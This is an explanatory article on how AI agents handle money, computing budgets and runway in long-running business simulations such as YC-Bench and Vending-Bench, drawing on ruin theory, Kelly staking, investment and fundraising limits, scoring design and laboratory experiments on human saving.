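# How well AI agents manage limited money, computing budgets and runway over long periods

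## Budgets, runway and what an AI agent is asked to do with them

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. Researchers and companies now give them budgets to manage over weeks, months or simulated years. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a test of long-range planning, puts an agent in charge of a simulated start-up with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent cannot hire or fire anyone. The company pays salaries on the first working day of each month and earns money only when its staff finish a contract on time. The simulation lasts a year unless the balance falls below zero, which bankrupts the company and ends the run.

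At the midpoints of the salary bands in the test's settings, eight employees cost roughly $47,000 a month, so with no income the opening balance of $200,000 covers four payrolls but not a fifth. Twelve payrolls come to about $560,000, so the agent has to earn some $360,000 to end the year at zero. In practice it needs rather more, because every completed contract raises the pay of the people who worked on it. It also has to be selective about contracts, since a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward.

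### How an agent works, and how it forgets

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software acts on the text it produces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any operation the model can request by name, such as reading the bank balance, sending an email or assigning an employee to a contract.

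In each pass through the loop, the software shows the model its instructions, the recent history and the newest results. The model writes out its reasoning and names a tool. The software executes the request, adds the result to the history and starts again. In the start-up, the agent might read a status report, look through the contracts on offer, accept one, assign three employees to it and advance the simulation to the next event. A year takes hundreds of these turns. In these simulations, costs accrue and the world changes whether or not the agent acts, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoVend*, a test with twenty simulated vending machines.

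The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. An agent may go bankrupt because the model reasons badly about money, or because the harness left last week's bill out of the text the model was reading.

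Bills get left out because the model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Providers also charge by the token, so an agent costs money to run even when it buys nothing. The model can't use text that has dropped out of the window unless something brings it back. In a post on long-running agents quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

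In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine. The model's context holds the last 30,000 tokens of its history, about 22,500 words, and goods arrive a few days after they are ordered. If the agent emails an order for drinks on Monday, the supplier's replies, sales reports and stock counts may have pushed that email out of the context by Wednesday. The agent then has a nearly empty machine and a lower bank balance than it would expect, with nothing in its context to connect the two. It may well order the same drinks again and pay twice. An email announces the delivery, but it arrives too late to inform Wednesday's decision.

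The usual remedy is a scratchpad, where the agent writes notes that remain available after older text leaves the context window. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office and gave it tools for noting information such as current balances and projected cash flow, because the full history would have overwhelmed the window. Harnesses handle such notes differently. YC-Bench keeps the last 20 turns and shows the model its scratchpad on every turn. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which simulates 500 days of a software company, wipes the history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the instructions and one memory file. In Vending-Bench, the agent has to retrieve its own notes, so they help only if it thinks to look.

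Many harnesses also have the model summarise older history to save space, a practice called compaction. Anthropic's engineers warn that an overly aggressive summary can drop details whose importance appears only later. An order already paid for but not yet delivered could be one such detail. The same engineers observe that a model recalls information less accurately as its context window fills, so a larger window only partly solves the problem.

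### The arithmetic of running out

A budget is the total an agent may spend. It is usually cash, but it can also be tokens, working time or requests for information. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a simulated lender's finances, allows it 20 requests for information a month and takes $5,000 off the final score for each one it makes.

The burn rate is the net amount of cash a business loses per month or day. Carta, a company that sells software to start-ups, distinguishes gross burn, which is all spending, from net burn, which subtracts revenue; "burn" here always means the net figure. Runway is the time until cash reaches zero at the current burn rate. The formula in BDC's *Cash runway*, a glossary entry from Canada's public development bank, is a single division:

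runway = cash balance ÷ burn rate

A company with $120,000 and a burn of $10,000 a month has 12 months of runway. If it hires someone at $5,000 a month, the burn rises to $15,000 and the runway falls by a third, to 8 months, before the new employee has done any work.

That may still be a good decision, since the new employee presumably brings something in. How good depends on the payback delay, the time between spending money and receiving what the spending earns. Suppose the hire eventually adds $12,000 a month in revenue, which cuts the burn from $15,000 to $3,000. The company's fate then turns on when this revenue begins:

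| Revenue from the hire begins after | Cash left at that point | Cash runs out after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $60,000 | 24 months |
| 6 months | $30,000 | 16 months |
| 7 months | $15,000 | 12 months |
| 8 months | $0 | 8 months |
| (no hire) | | 12 months |

If the delay is four months, the hire doubles how long the company lasts. At seven months the hire makes no difference, and at eight the company runs out of money on the day the new income was due to start. The employee is equally productive in every row. Businesses fail this way while holding investments that would have paid off, so a founder (or an agent) cannot judge a purchase by its return alone.

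A buffer is cash kept out of any plan in case of bad luck. If the company keeps its last $30,000 as a buffer, it has enough cash to wait six months for the hire to pay off, and a one-month delay leaves it with $15,000. Without a buffer, it could plan to wait eight months, but any delay would then ruin it. Ruin means cash falling below the level at which the business or simulation ends, and designers set that level differently. YC-Bench ends the simulation when the balance goes negative. Backlund and Petersson's vending business starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and ends early only if it fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

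The horizon, the total period over which the agent acts and is scored, also matters. If a company makes the hire whose revenue begins after six months, by the end of month 9 it has paid $45,000 in salary and received $36,000, so the hire has left it with less cash. By the end of month 12 it has paid $60,000 and received $72,000. An agent should therefore make this hire if it is scored at twelve months but not if it is scored at nine.

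Dividing cash by burn gives only a rough estimate of runway. BDC cautions against measuring burn over a period as short as two months, because spending fluctuates. The calculation is also accurate only if burn stays constant, but the start-up's payroll rises with every finished contract. Payroll is also paid all at once, so the balance looks healthiest the day before payday.

### Three questions about the agent

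The most basic question is whether an agent spends its budget on the uses that return the most. In AutoVend, twenty machines draw on one warehouse, so a crate sent to the factory is unavailable to the campus, and each restocking visit costs 35 yuan. Outsiders can rarely tell what the best division would have been, but a simulation's designers sometimes can because they wrote the rules. Chen and colleagues know which advertising channel works best for each group of customers, so they can measure how much of an agent's advertising money goes to those channels.

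An agent also has to balance early investment against survival. It can spend so much on hiring, stock and advertising that a late payment bankrupts it, or it can hoard its opening cash and end the period no richer. The two errors look quite different in a score table, and the remedy for one makes the other worse.

The remaining question is whether the agent notices and acts when little is left. This takes three abilities in sequence. Say the company has $30,000 and burns $15,000 a month. The agent has to see the balance, so an up-to-date figure must be in its context window. It has to work out that the money will last two months, which is too short for anything that takes six months to pay back. And it has to change course, by dropping a project, cutting an order or asking for money. An agent can do the first two and still fail at the third, correctly noting that two months remain and then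 carrying on as before. Similarly, He and colleagues describe coherence over long periods as a pipeline in which an agent must perceive, record, retrieve and act consistently.

Tests differ in which of these steps they leave to the agent. YC-Bench prints funds, payroll and an estimate of the runway at the start of every turn, so the agent sees its balance without having to ask. In the simulated lender, the agent has to request the cash balance with one tool, request a projection of future cash with another, and raise funds through a separate action, so the log shows which of these it neglected. Chen and colleagues test the working-out step directly by having the agent forecast, each simulated week, how much cash it will hold four weeks later.

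An agent also has to act well before its cash runs out. In the lender's case, new funds arrive between one and six months after a successful request. To be certain of getting the money in time, an agent with eight months of runway must ask within the next two months, while its balance still looks comfortable, and earlier if the first request might fail.

### Scores, baselines and repeated runs

The simplest score is final cash, which CEO-Bench and YC-Bench both use. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to Vending-Bench, also uses it; according to Epoch AI's page, the headline number is the bank balance after a simulated year. Other designers count more than cash. Backlund and Petersson add unsold stock at its wholesale price, and Shi and colleagues add unexpired stock at cost. Han and colleagues give a score of zero to any company whose cash goes negative, and value the rest at five times the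 last year's revenue plus cash, minus the charge for enquiries.

These choices change which behaviour is sensible. If only cash counts, unsold stock is worth nothing on the last day, so a good agent stops restocking and investing as the end approaches. Under Han and colleagues' formula, a dollar of yearly revenue is worth five dollars in the bank, so winding the business down would be a mistake. An agent that lets customers leave in the final months may therefore be failing, or it may be acting sensibly given how it is scored.

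A final balance means little without a baseline, which is the result that a person, a fixed rule or a simple program gets on the same task. The baseline used by He and colleagues is deliberately weak, a greedy rule that always accepts the best-paid contract on offer and assigns everybody to it. Chen and colleagues' rule is harder to beat than the word "simple" suggests, because they tested many versions of it in the simulator and kept the best, while the agents got no such practice. Human baselines tend to be small. Vending-Bench used one newcomer working for five hours, and the lender simulation used two finance professionals.

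One run per model is not enough, because a model acts differently each time it attempts the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software repairs and found that repeated attempts diverged early, often within the first few per cent of the text, and that small differences then grew into different strategies. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not prevent this. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.68 out of 1, even though the software started in the same state each time.

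Bankruptcy makes the problem worse, because one bad month can erase the rest of the year. YC-Bench and CEO-Bench both run each model three times, which gives only a rough picture. A model that survives half the time on average will survive all three runs, or none of them, a quarter of the time. YC-Bench uses three different seeds, which fix random events such as the arrival of customers, so its results mix the model's inconsistency with differences between the simulated worlds. CEO-Bench repeats the same seed three times and then analyses each model's best run. The best run shows what a model is capable of, but someone deciding whether to trust it with $200,000 would also want to see its worst run.

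## What theory says a sensible agent would do

Well-run businesses can also go bankrupt through bad luck, so a bankruptcy is weak evidence about the judgement of whoever was in charge. Probability theory gives a rough estimate of how often luck alone should ruin a business, and rough limits on how much a business can safely stake, how much it can invest and how long it can wait before asking for money.

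### How much cash makes ruin unlikely

A business that gains $10,000 in a good month and loses $10,000 in a bad one makes $2,000 a month on average if each month has a 60% chance of being good. It can still run out of money if enough bad months come close together.

A business that has a 60% chance of gaining $10,000 each month and a 40% chance of losing $10,000 has some chance, r, of ever falling $10,000 below its current cash level. It has a 40% chance of doing so next month. Otherwise it gains $10,000 and then has to fall two steps of $10,000, which has a chance of r². So r = 0.4 + 0.6r², which gives r = 2/3. (The other solution, r = 1, applies only to a business that doesn't make money on average.) A business with $50,000 has to fall five steps to run out of money, and the chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or 13.2%. With $100,000 it has to fall ten, and the chance is 1.7%. Lecture notes from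 Columbia University give the general rule for an insurer that gains one unit with probability p and loses one with probability q. With i units in reserve, its chance of ruin is (q/p)ⁱ if p is more than one half, and ruin is certain otherwise.

Actual months come in more than two sizes. The usual approximation lets cash drift and fluctuate continuously. Write C for cash, m for mean monthly profit and s for volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the monthly result (roughly, how far a typical month strays from the mean). Then

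chance of ever running out ≈ exp(−2mC/s²)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With m = $2,000 and s = $10,000, the formula gives 13.5% at $50,000 and 1.8% at $100,000, close to the step-by-step answers. Maher, in *A Note on the Ruin Problem with Risky Investments*, describes it as a "back of the envelope" calculation for insurers. Doubling the cash squares the chance of ruin, and doubling the monthly profit has the same effect. Volatility matters more than either: if s doubles to $20,000, the risk at $50,000 rises from 13.5% to 61%.

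The formula assumes that m and s never change, that one month's luck doesn't affect the next, and that nobody takes money out. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) gives a version with steady withdrawals, which are subtracted from m. Withdrawing $1,000 a month from the business with $50,000 raises its chance of ruin from 13.5% to 37%. These are the chances that the business ever fails. Without withdrawals, its chance of failing within the first year is only about 5%.

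An agent also has to estimate m from its own accounts. When monthly results vary by $10,000, the average of twelve of them is typically off by about $2,900, which is more than the $2,000 the agent is trying to measure. So after a year, the agent can't reliably tell this business from one that makes nothing on average and will eventually fail. This uncertainty is a good reason to hold more cash than the formula gives.

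The formula doesn't help a start-up that is still losing money, because ruin is certain unless something changes. A more useful measure is the chance that cash reaches a safer level before it reaches zero, and UC San Diego's *MATH180C*, a course on random processes, gives a formula for it. Starting from $50,000 with the same volatility, a business that makes $2,000 a month on average has an 88% chance of reaching $100,000 before it runs out, while one that loses $2,000 a month on average has a 12% chance. The second business can't count on luck and has to raise its average monthly cash flow, which usually means spending money it may not get back.

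### How much to stake on a favourable bet

The business above risked $10,000 every month, however rich or poor it was. An agent can usually choose how much to put at risk. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the best choice for a gambler who has an edge and can stake the winnings again. For a bet at even odds, where the gambler either doubles the stake or loses it, the rule is

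best stake, as a share of current wealth = 2p − 1

where p is the chance of winning. With a 60% chance, the stake is 20%. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, take a gambler with $25, who should stake $5 on the first toss of such a coin, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss.

Staking more raises the average result but makes most gamblers poorer. The table shows what happens to $100 over ten bets at these odds.

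| Stake each time | $100 after six wins and four losses | Mean over all possible results |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $116 | $122 |
| 20% | $122 | $148 |
| 40% | $98 | $216 |
| 50% | $71 | $259 |
| 100% | $0 | $619 |

A gambler who stakes half their money on every bet and wins six out of ten, the expected number, still ends up with 29% less, because gains and losses multiply. A win at a 50% stake turns $100 into $150, and a loss then turns $150 into $75. At a 20% stake, the same pair leaves $96, and the extra wins more than make up the difference. Above a stake of about 39%, wealth shrinks in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. The means in the last column come from rare lucky streaks. In the bottom row, the mean is $619 because 0.6% of gamblers win all ten bets and hold $102,400, while the rest have nothing. Even at the Kelly stake, the gap between the mean and the median becomes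 huge over time. Haghani and Dewey calculate that after 300 bets, $25 becomes $3.2 million on average but only $10,504 in the median case.

Staking too little is also a mistake, though a milder one. Haghani and Dewey simulated a version of the game that stopped paying at $250. Gamblers who always staked between 10% and 20% reached the cap about 95% of the time, so a fairly wide range of stakes works well. Those who staked 5% or 40% reached it only about 70% of the time.

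The rule assumes that the gambler knows the odds, but an agent choosing an advertising campaign does not. If the agent believes its chance of winning is 60% when it is really 55%, the 20% stake produces no growth. An agent that is unsure of its odds should therefore stake less than the formula suggests. Kelly also listed cases where the rule fails. For example, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week, and forbids him to reinvest his winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

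A gambler who always stakes a fifth of what is left never quite reaches zero, but a company can run out of money because it has wages to pay. For this purpose, its wealth is only the cash that its coming bills don't already claim. Keeping that reserve in a volatile asset can ruin the company. Maher proves that, if there is no upper limit on the size of a claim, an insurer that keeps all its capital in a risky asset is certain to fail, however much it starts with, when the asset's average return is less than half the square of its volatility. Shares that return 8% a year on average with 50% volatility meet this condition, since half the square of 50% is 12.5%. The insurer fails for the same reason that the gambler who stakes half of what is left each time goes broke.

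### The largest investment a company can survive

Investments in a business also take time to pay. Suppose a start-up has $100,000, burns $10,000 a month, and can put money into a product that will begin to earn after six months. It needs $60,000 for its bills in the meantime, so it can invest at most $40,000. With b for the monthly burn and D for the payback delay in months,

largest investment = C − bD

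This assumes that the company pays for the product at the start, and that from month six the new income covers the burn.

It also assumes that every month goes to plan. If monthly cash flow has a standard deviation of $5,000, the six-month total has a standard deviation of $5,000 × √6, or about $12,200. The multiplier is √6 rather than 6 because good and bad months partly cancel. Under a normal distribution, only 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations (about $20,000) below the mean. A company that wants to be 95% sure of reaching month six should therefore hold back $20,000, which halves the largest investment it can make to $20,000.

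This approximation slightly understates the risk because it considers only the balance in month six. Cash can fall below zero in month five, bankrupting the company even if month six would have brought the balance back above zero. Counting those cases, the risk is closer to 6% than 5%, and getting it back to 5% takes a buffer of about $21,000. A late product is a bigger danger, because each month of delay costs $10,000 and a two-month delay uses up the entire buffer. A sensible agent would therefore use a pessimistic figure for D.

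This result sets an upper limit on investment, but a company shouldn't necessarily invest that much, and investing less isn't always safer. *Should Start-up Companies Be Cautious?* (Archibald, Thomas and colleagues, 2002) models a start-up manufacturer that decides how many components to buy to maximise its chance of long-term survival. The start-up should buy more cautiously than an established firm, but not too cautiously, and the best policy doesn't move steadily in one direction as capital grows. Holding on to cash protects a company only if its income already covers its bills. In the example above, if the start-up invests nothing, its $100,000 runs out in month ten.

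### When to start asking for money

The same reasoning gives the latest safe moment to ask for new funds. Say that money takes up to six months to arrive after a successful request, as in the simulated lender described earlier. With L for that lead time,

cash at which to ask = bL + buffer

For the start-up, this is $60,000 plus the same $20,000 buffer, or $80,000, which is eight months of runway. If the first investor might take a month and then refuse, the company has to allow for seven months of bills and a slightly larger buffer, which raises the trigger to about $92,000. Asking even earlier would be safer, but new money usually costs interest or a share of the company, so there is some reason to wait.

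A company that starts with $100,000 and invests up to the $20,000 limit immediately drops to $80,000, the level at which it should request new funds. If it waits until month six to see whether the product sells, it will have about $20,000 left, enough for two months, while new funds could take six months to arrive. An agent that invests up to the limit should therefore request funds at the same time, unless it can cut its costs if the product fails.

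### What changes when the end date is known

Most simulations stop on a day that the agent knows in advance. If only cash counts on that day, an investment that costs I and then brings in R a month is worth making only when

months remaining > D + I/R

Suppose $12,000 of product development adds $3,000 a month after a six-month delay. It recovers its cost four months after that, so it makes sense only with more than ten months left. A $2,000 advertising campaign that brings in $2,000 a month after a one-month delay needs just over two months. A sensible agent would therefore stop investing in product development ten months before the end, keep advertising until about two months before the end, and spend the last weeks collecting money from existing customers.

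This is called harvesting, which means taking income from existing customers, stock or reputation without paying to renew them. Harvesting near the end of a simulation scored on cash does not suggest that the agent has lost track of its task, even if customers leave. But an agent that drops the two-month advertising campaign with a year to go is giving up profit, unless it is too short of cash to wait for the return.

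An agent also needs a smaller buffer towards the end. With one month left and the same $5,000 volatility, a 95% buffer is about $8,200 instead of $20,000. But few purchases can pay for themselves in the remaining time, so a large idle balance in the final weeks is usually harmless.

### What the scoring rewards

A fixed end also weakens the case for the Kelly stake. Kelly accepted that if play stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with owning a fortune. In a simulation, the scoring sets these relative values, sometimes without the designers having thought much about them.

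Suppose an agent is scored on its final cash, and bankruptcy counts as zero. It can follow a safe plan that ends with $1 million, or a risky one with a 20% chance of ending with $12 million and an 80% chance of bankruptcy. The risky plan is worth $2.4 million on average, so an agent told to maximise its expected score should choose it, even though it will usually go bankrupt.

Reporting only the best of several runs makes the risky plan look even better. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the published figure would be $12 million about half the time. (Chen and colleagues, who headline each model's best run, list bankruptcy as $0 but print the number of bankruptcies beside the result.) On a single run, the gamble beats the safe $1 million on average only if its chance of success is above 8.3%. If the best of three runs is reported, a chance above 2.9%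 per run is enough. A gamble with a chance between those two figures earns less than the safe plan on average but still improves a model's place in the table. An agent has no reason to consider this unless someone tells it how the results will be reported, so the distortion affects the comparison between models more than the agent's own choices.

A score that cannot go below zero can also give an agent an incentive to take bets that lose money on average. Suppose an agent has $30,000 left and can take an even bet that either gains $100,000 or loses $200,000. The bet loses $50,000 on average. But the score after a loss is zero rather than minus $170,000, so taking the bet raises the agent's expected score from $30,000 to $65,000. In a real company, suppliers, lenders and staff would bear the $170,000 shortfall.

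Judging whether an agent was reckless therefore requires knowing what its designers asked it to maximise and which safer plans it could have followed, as well as how often it went bankrupt. The agent was reckless if a safer plan had an average score at least as high, because the extra risk gained it nothing on average. If the gamble raised the expected score, the agent did what its instructions implied, even if its log looks alarming. Someone who lends an agent their savings presumably considers bankruptcy worse than a score of zero, and should include that in the agent's instructions.

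### Whether one standard can fit every goal

One objection is that there is no single standard of "sensible", because gamblers with different goals can all calculate correctly and still choose different stakes. With the 60% coin, a gambler who cares only about the average outcome should stake everything, one who follows Kelly should stake 20%, and one who cannot bear any loss should stake nothing.

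More realistic models partly support the objection. Dutta and Radner studied a firm whose owner decides both which projects to run and when to withdraw money. An owner who wants the firm to survive withdraws nothing. An owner who wants the most profit, which they define as total withdrawals with later ones counting for less, lets cash build up to a ceiling and withdraws everything above it. Because cash never exceeds the ceiling, the firm is certain to eventually meet a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it, even though the owner's policy was optimal from the start.

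However, the two owners behave alike when money is short. Near zero cash, the profit-seeking owner also withdraws nothing and picks the projects with the highest ratio of mean profit to variance (the square of volatility). These projects keep the chance of ruin lowest, which matters most at that point because a bankrupt firm can never pay its owner again. Suppose one project makes $2,000 a month with a volatility of $10,000, and another makes $3,000 with a volatility of $20,000. If the firm has $50,000 and stays with one project for good, the chance of ruin is 13.5% with the first and 47% with the second. Both owners would choose the first project when cash is nearly gone, and the profit-seeking owner would move towards the second only as cash builds up.

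This agreement depends on the firm having a future worth protecting. Dutta and Radner's firm has no end date and always has a profitable project available. In the last week of a simulation that scores bankruptcy as zero, an agent with almost nothing left may do best to gamble. But if most of the period remains and the agent still has a profitable option, taking on more risk when nearly out of cash is a mistake by either owner's standards.

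Some choices are wrong whatever the goal. Examples are betting on tails when the coin favours heads, paying twice for one delivery, and starting a project that will earn nothing for six months when three months remain and only cash counts. An assessor can mark these as errors without knowing the agent's attitude to risk. Other decisions, such as how large a reserve to keep, can be judged only against a goal, which the assessor has to take from the agent's instructions. The objection is therefore right about those decisions, and it is a good argument against ranking agents by a single number, but assessors can still judge plenty of other conduct.

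### When it pays to stop looking

The calculations above take time and data, which also cost money. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and firms seldom have enough of either to find the best option. Instead they "satisfice", as he called it. They decide what would be good enough, look at options one after another, and take the first that qualifies. If good options turn up easily, they raise their standards, and if none appears, they lower them.

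An agent choosing among hundreds of contracts might accept the first one that its staff can finish on time and that covers the next payroll. It will miss some better contracts, but this is sensible if finding them would cost more than they would add. A fixed rule such as "never let an investment leave less than eight months of bills in the bank" is a similar shortcut. It accounts for most of what a detailed calculation of buffers and lead times would, but the agent only has to estimate its burn rate.

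The same comparison applies to buying information. Information is worth paying for only if it could change a decision, and only up to the amount by which that change would improve the result on average. Say a $20,000 campaign has an even chance of bringing in $50,000 or nothing. Without research, the agent should run it, for an average profit of $5,000. With perfectly reliable research, it would run the campaign only in the good case, for an average profit of $15,000 (half of $30,000), so the research is worth up to $10,000.

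Less reliable research is worth less, and its value reaches zero sooner than one might expect. If the report is right 80% of the time, it is worth $5,000. At 60% it is worth nothing, although it does contain information. After an unfavourable report the campaign still has a 40% chance of bringing in $50,000, which covers its cost on average, so the agent has no reason to cancel. (These figures treat a dollar lost and a dollar gained as equal. A company that the loss of $20,000 would bankrupt should pay more.)

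Information is also worth more to an agent with more money to act on it. Kelly's gambler has a private wire with tips on games between equally matched teams. If the tips are right 60% of the time, the gambler's wealth can grow by about 2% per bet, but it would not grow without them. A gambler with $25 should therefore pay at most about 50 cents for a tip, and one with $10,000 at most about $200.

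Checking the bank balance uses one of an agent's turns and sometimes incurs a fee. If a start-up should ask for funds when its balance falls to $80,000, it gains almost nothing from checking daily while it holds $500,000. When it holds $85,000 and spends $10,000 a month, a single check can determine whether it asks in time.

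## How people manage limited budgets

Economists study how well people manage limited budgets by paying them to play saving games in which a computer can calculate the best plan. In each round, the player receives an uncertain income, decides how much to spend and saves the rest. Spending earns points, which are converted into cash at the end of the session, but each extra unit spent in a round earns fewer points than the one before. Players therefore do best by spending fairly evenly across rounds, which requires keeping a reserve for rounds when income is low.

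### Saving when the best plan is known

*Optimal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Hey and Dardanoni, 1987) reports an early large experiment of this kind, with 128 people and sixteen versions of the game. Players knew the average and spread of their income, could not borrow, and faced a fixed chance each round that the game would end. Because people differ in how much risk they accept, Hey and Dardanoni also used separate questions to estimate each player's attitude to risk, then calculated the best plan for that attitude.

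Players departed significantly from those plans. *Macroeconomics*, Duffy's survey of laboratory research, explains that their spending depended on what they had earned in earlier rounds, although those earnings should have mattered only through the money left over from them. Players did respond in the right direction when the rules changed. For instance, a different return on savings shifted their spending as theory predicts.

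People could still badly misjudge how much to change their spending. Duffy reports figures from a 25-round game by Carbone and Hey in which a player was either employed or unemployed. When the chance of keeping a job rose, employed players should have spent about 15 units more, but they spent about 40 more. When the chance of finding a job rose, unemployed players should also have spent about 15 more, but they spent about one less.

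People struggle partly because the best plan is hard to compute. The standard method finds the best decision for the last round, then for the round before it, and so on back to the present. Köhler (1996), in *Bounded Rationality in Savings Decisions*, gave players a calculator for trying out plans and recorded what they tried. Players looked a few rounds ahead, acted as if the game would end there, and repeated the exercise every round or two. He found little sign that anyone worked backwards. In a later experiment that Duffy describes, the median player looked three rounds ahead. Tests of reasoning and working memory predicted how well people saved, but personality tests did not.

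When Köhler simulated his players' strategy of looking only a few rounds ahead, using the experiment's settings, it did nearly as well as the best plan. But these games had no investments that took a long time to pay back. Someone who looks three months ahead sees only the cost of a product that starts to earn after six, and will either reject it or buy it without checking whether the cash will last until then. This error comes from limited computation, so a machine that plans only a few steps ahead could make it too.

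### How much practice and copying help

In *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments*, Brown, Chua and Camerer (2009) set a harder saving problem and had each player attempt it in seven simulated lifetimes of 30 rounds. Underlying income started at 100 and grew by 5% a round. Actual income was that amount multiplied by a random factor, which in about a third of rounds was either less than 0.37 times or more than 2.7 times its median. Players could not borrow, and their savings earned no interest.

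Spending also formed a habit. After each round, the habit level was 70% of its old value plus whatever the player had just spent (Brown, 2008, *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*). The higher the habit level, the fewer points the same spending earned, so heavy early spending made later rounds less rewarding. In one worked example, the best plan was to save until about round 20, building up a reserve of about six rounds' income, and then draw it down.

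Thirty-six students learned by practice alone. In their first life they spent too much until about round 20, then often spent too little. By the fourth life their average score was within 80% of the best plan's, and their spending no longer differed significantly from the best available. Brown judged each decision against the best one available given the player's cash and habits at that point. This is fairer than comparing everybody with one ideal path, because a player who wastes money in round 3 and then manages the rest well has made only one mistake, even though their balance stays below the ideal for many rounds.

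Another 36 students began by looking at the records of three earlier players: the highest earner, the lowest earner and one picked at random. In their first life they scored about as well as the other group did from the fourth life onwards. Over the whole experiment, their decisions were 24% closer to the best ones than the other group's were. Copying the highest earner could have misled them, since that player had overspent in later rounds and still did well because of a run of good income.

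*Precautionary saving and social learning across generations* (Ballinger, Palumbo and Wilcox, 2003) studied how people learned from each other in "families" of three. The first member played 60 rounds. The second watched rounds 21 to 40, then played their own rounds. The third watched the second in the same way, and in some families the two could talk. Players tended to spend too much early on and run short later, but the third generation came significantly closer to the best plan than the first.

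These results probably overstate how well people in general manage limited budgets. Brown's players were students at the California Institute of Technology and the National University of Singapore, and they played through seven simulated lives in about 90 minutes. A business owner usually gets one attempt and sees the consequences years after the decision.

Practice also helps less with some errors than with others. In *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings* (Duffy and Orland, 2025), students played through 30 simulated lives of only three rounds each, and their errors shrank by just 13% to 25%. In half of these lives, players knew from the start that they could not borrow in round two. They should have saved more in round one to prepare, but did not. This may not have been a failure to think ahead, because Duffy and Orland found that many players disliked debt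 and avoided borrowing even when it was sensible, so losing the option gave them little reason to prepare.

Avoiding debt can also be expensive. Duffy's survey describes an experiment by Meissner in which some players' income rose over their lives in the game, so the best plan was to borrow early and repay later. Most players borrowed almost nothing, and repeating the game barely changed this. A founder with the same reluctance would turn down a loan they could easily repay from a profitable product.

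### Knowing the plan and failing to follow it

People might also understand the best plan and spend too much anyway, because spending is tempting. Brown and his co-authors tested this with 52 thirsty students, who had agreed not to drink for four hours and ate salty snacks on arrival. The students played two lives for money, then one for sips of cola, with a minute for each round. One group drank each reward immediately, and the other received it ten minutes later.

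Both groups faced the same problem with the same information. The group that drank at once overspent more in the early rounds and ended up with less cola, an average of 179 millilitres against the other group's 226. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.047 on a one-tailed test, although a rank-based test gave 0.015). The behaviour of the group that drank at once is consistent with valuing anything not available immediately at 60% to 70% of its full value.

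Only the delay differed between the groups, so temptation explains this gap better than poor arithmetic does. AI agents don't get thirsty, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same gap in them. But players also overspent in the first lifetime they played for money, and they largely stopped after practising or studying examples, which suggests that they had not yet worked out how much to save.

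### Borrowing from later rounds

In these saving games, everyone had similar means. In *An exercise in self-replication*, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir revisit their 2012 theory about people who have too little. According to the theory, scarcity narrows attention to the most pressing need. Someone struggling to pay for groceries budgets carefully for them but overlooks next month's rent. The same narrow focus leads them to accept an expensive loan, because the loan helps today and its cost comes later.

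They tested this by making players "rich" or "poor" at random, which rules out differences in character or upbringing as an explanation. The five original games had 60 to 143 players each. In 2019 they published repeats of all five, with 876 to 1,439 players in each analysis and methods registered in advance.

One game resembled Angry Birds, in which players fire birds from a slingshot. Poor players had three shots per level and rich players had fifteen. Some could borrow shots from later levels, giving up two later shots for each one borrowed. In the repeat experiment, scarcity made players more careful with their shots. Poor players aimed the first shot of a level for about 3.3 seconds, compared with about 2.5 for rich players. Among players who could not borrow, the poor also earned more points per shot, 2.42 against 1.91.

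Being poor also led players to borrow too much. Borrowing was voluntary, yet poor players who could borrow scored 0.84 standard deviations below poor players who could not. Rich players did equally well either way.

Another game, a timed trivia quiz, shows how the losses build up. Poor players had 300 seconds for 20 questions, or 15 seconds each. Each second borrowed for the current question took two from the total, and after each question the game divided the remaining time equally among the questions left. A player who always takes 20 seconds would use up 25 on the first question, leaving 275 for the other 19, or about 14.5 each. Because the allowance keeps shrinking, each overrun is larger than the last. By the seventh question the allowance is 10 seconds, and the player runs out of time on the eleventh, having lost almost a third of the 300 seconds to interest. In the experiment, poor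 players' allowances shrank by an average of 9% of the starting amount per round, compared with 2% for rich players, and the poor players did not cut their borrowing to match.

Other findings from 2012 did much worse in the repeats:

| Measure | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget borrowed, slingshot game (poor / rich) | 24% / 2% | 20% / 3% |
| Share of budget borrowed, quiz (poor / rich) | 22% / 8% | 29% / 8% |
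| Share of budget borrowed, quiz with shrinking allowance (poor / rich) | 27% / 3% | 26% / 7% |
| Correct answers in a later concentration test, out of 80 (poor / rich) | 45.1 / 52.9 | 44.1 / 42.0 |
| Correlation between time spent aiming and shots borrowed (poor) | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Benefit of seeing the next question early, in standard deviations (poor / rich) | −0.04 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.15 |

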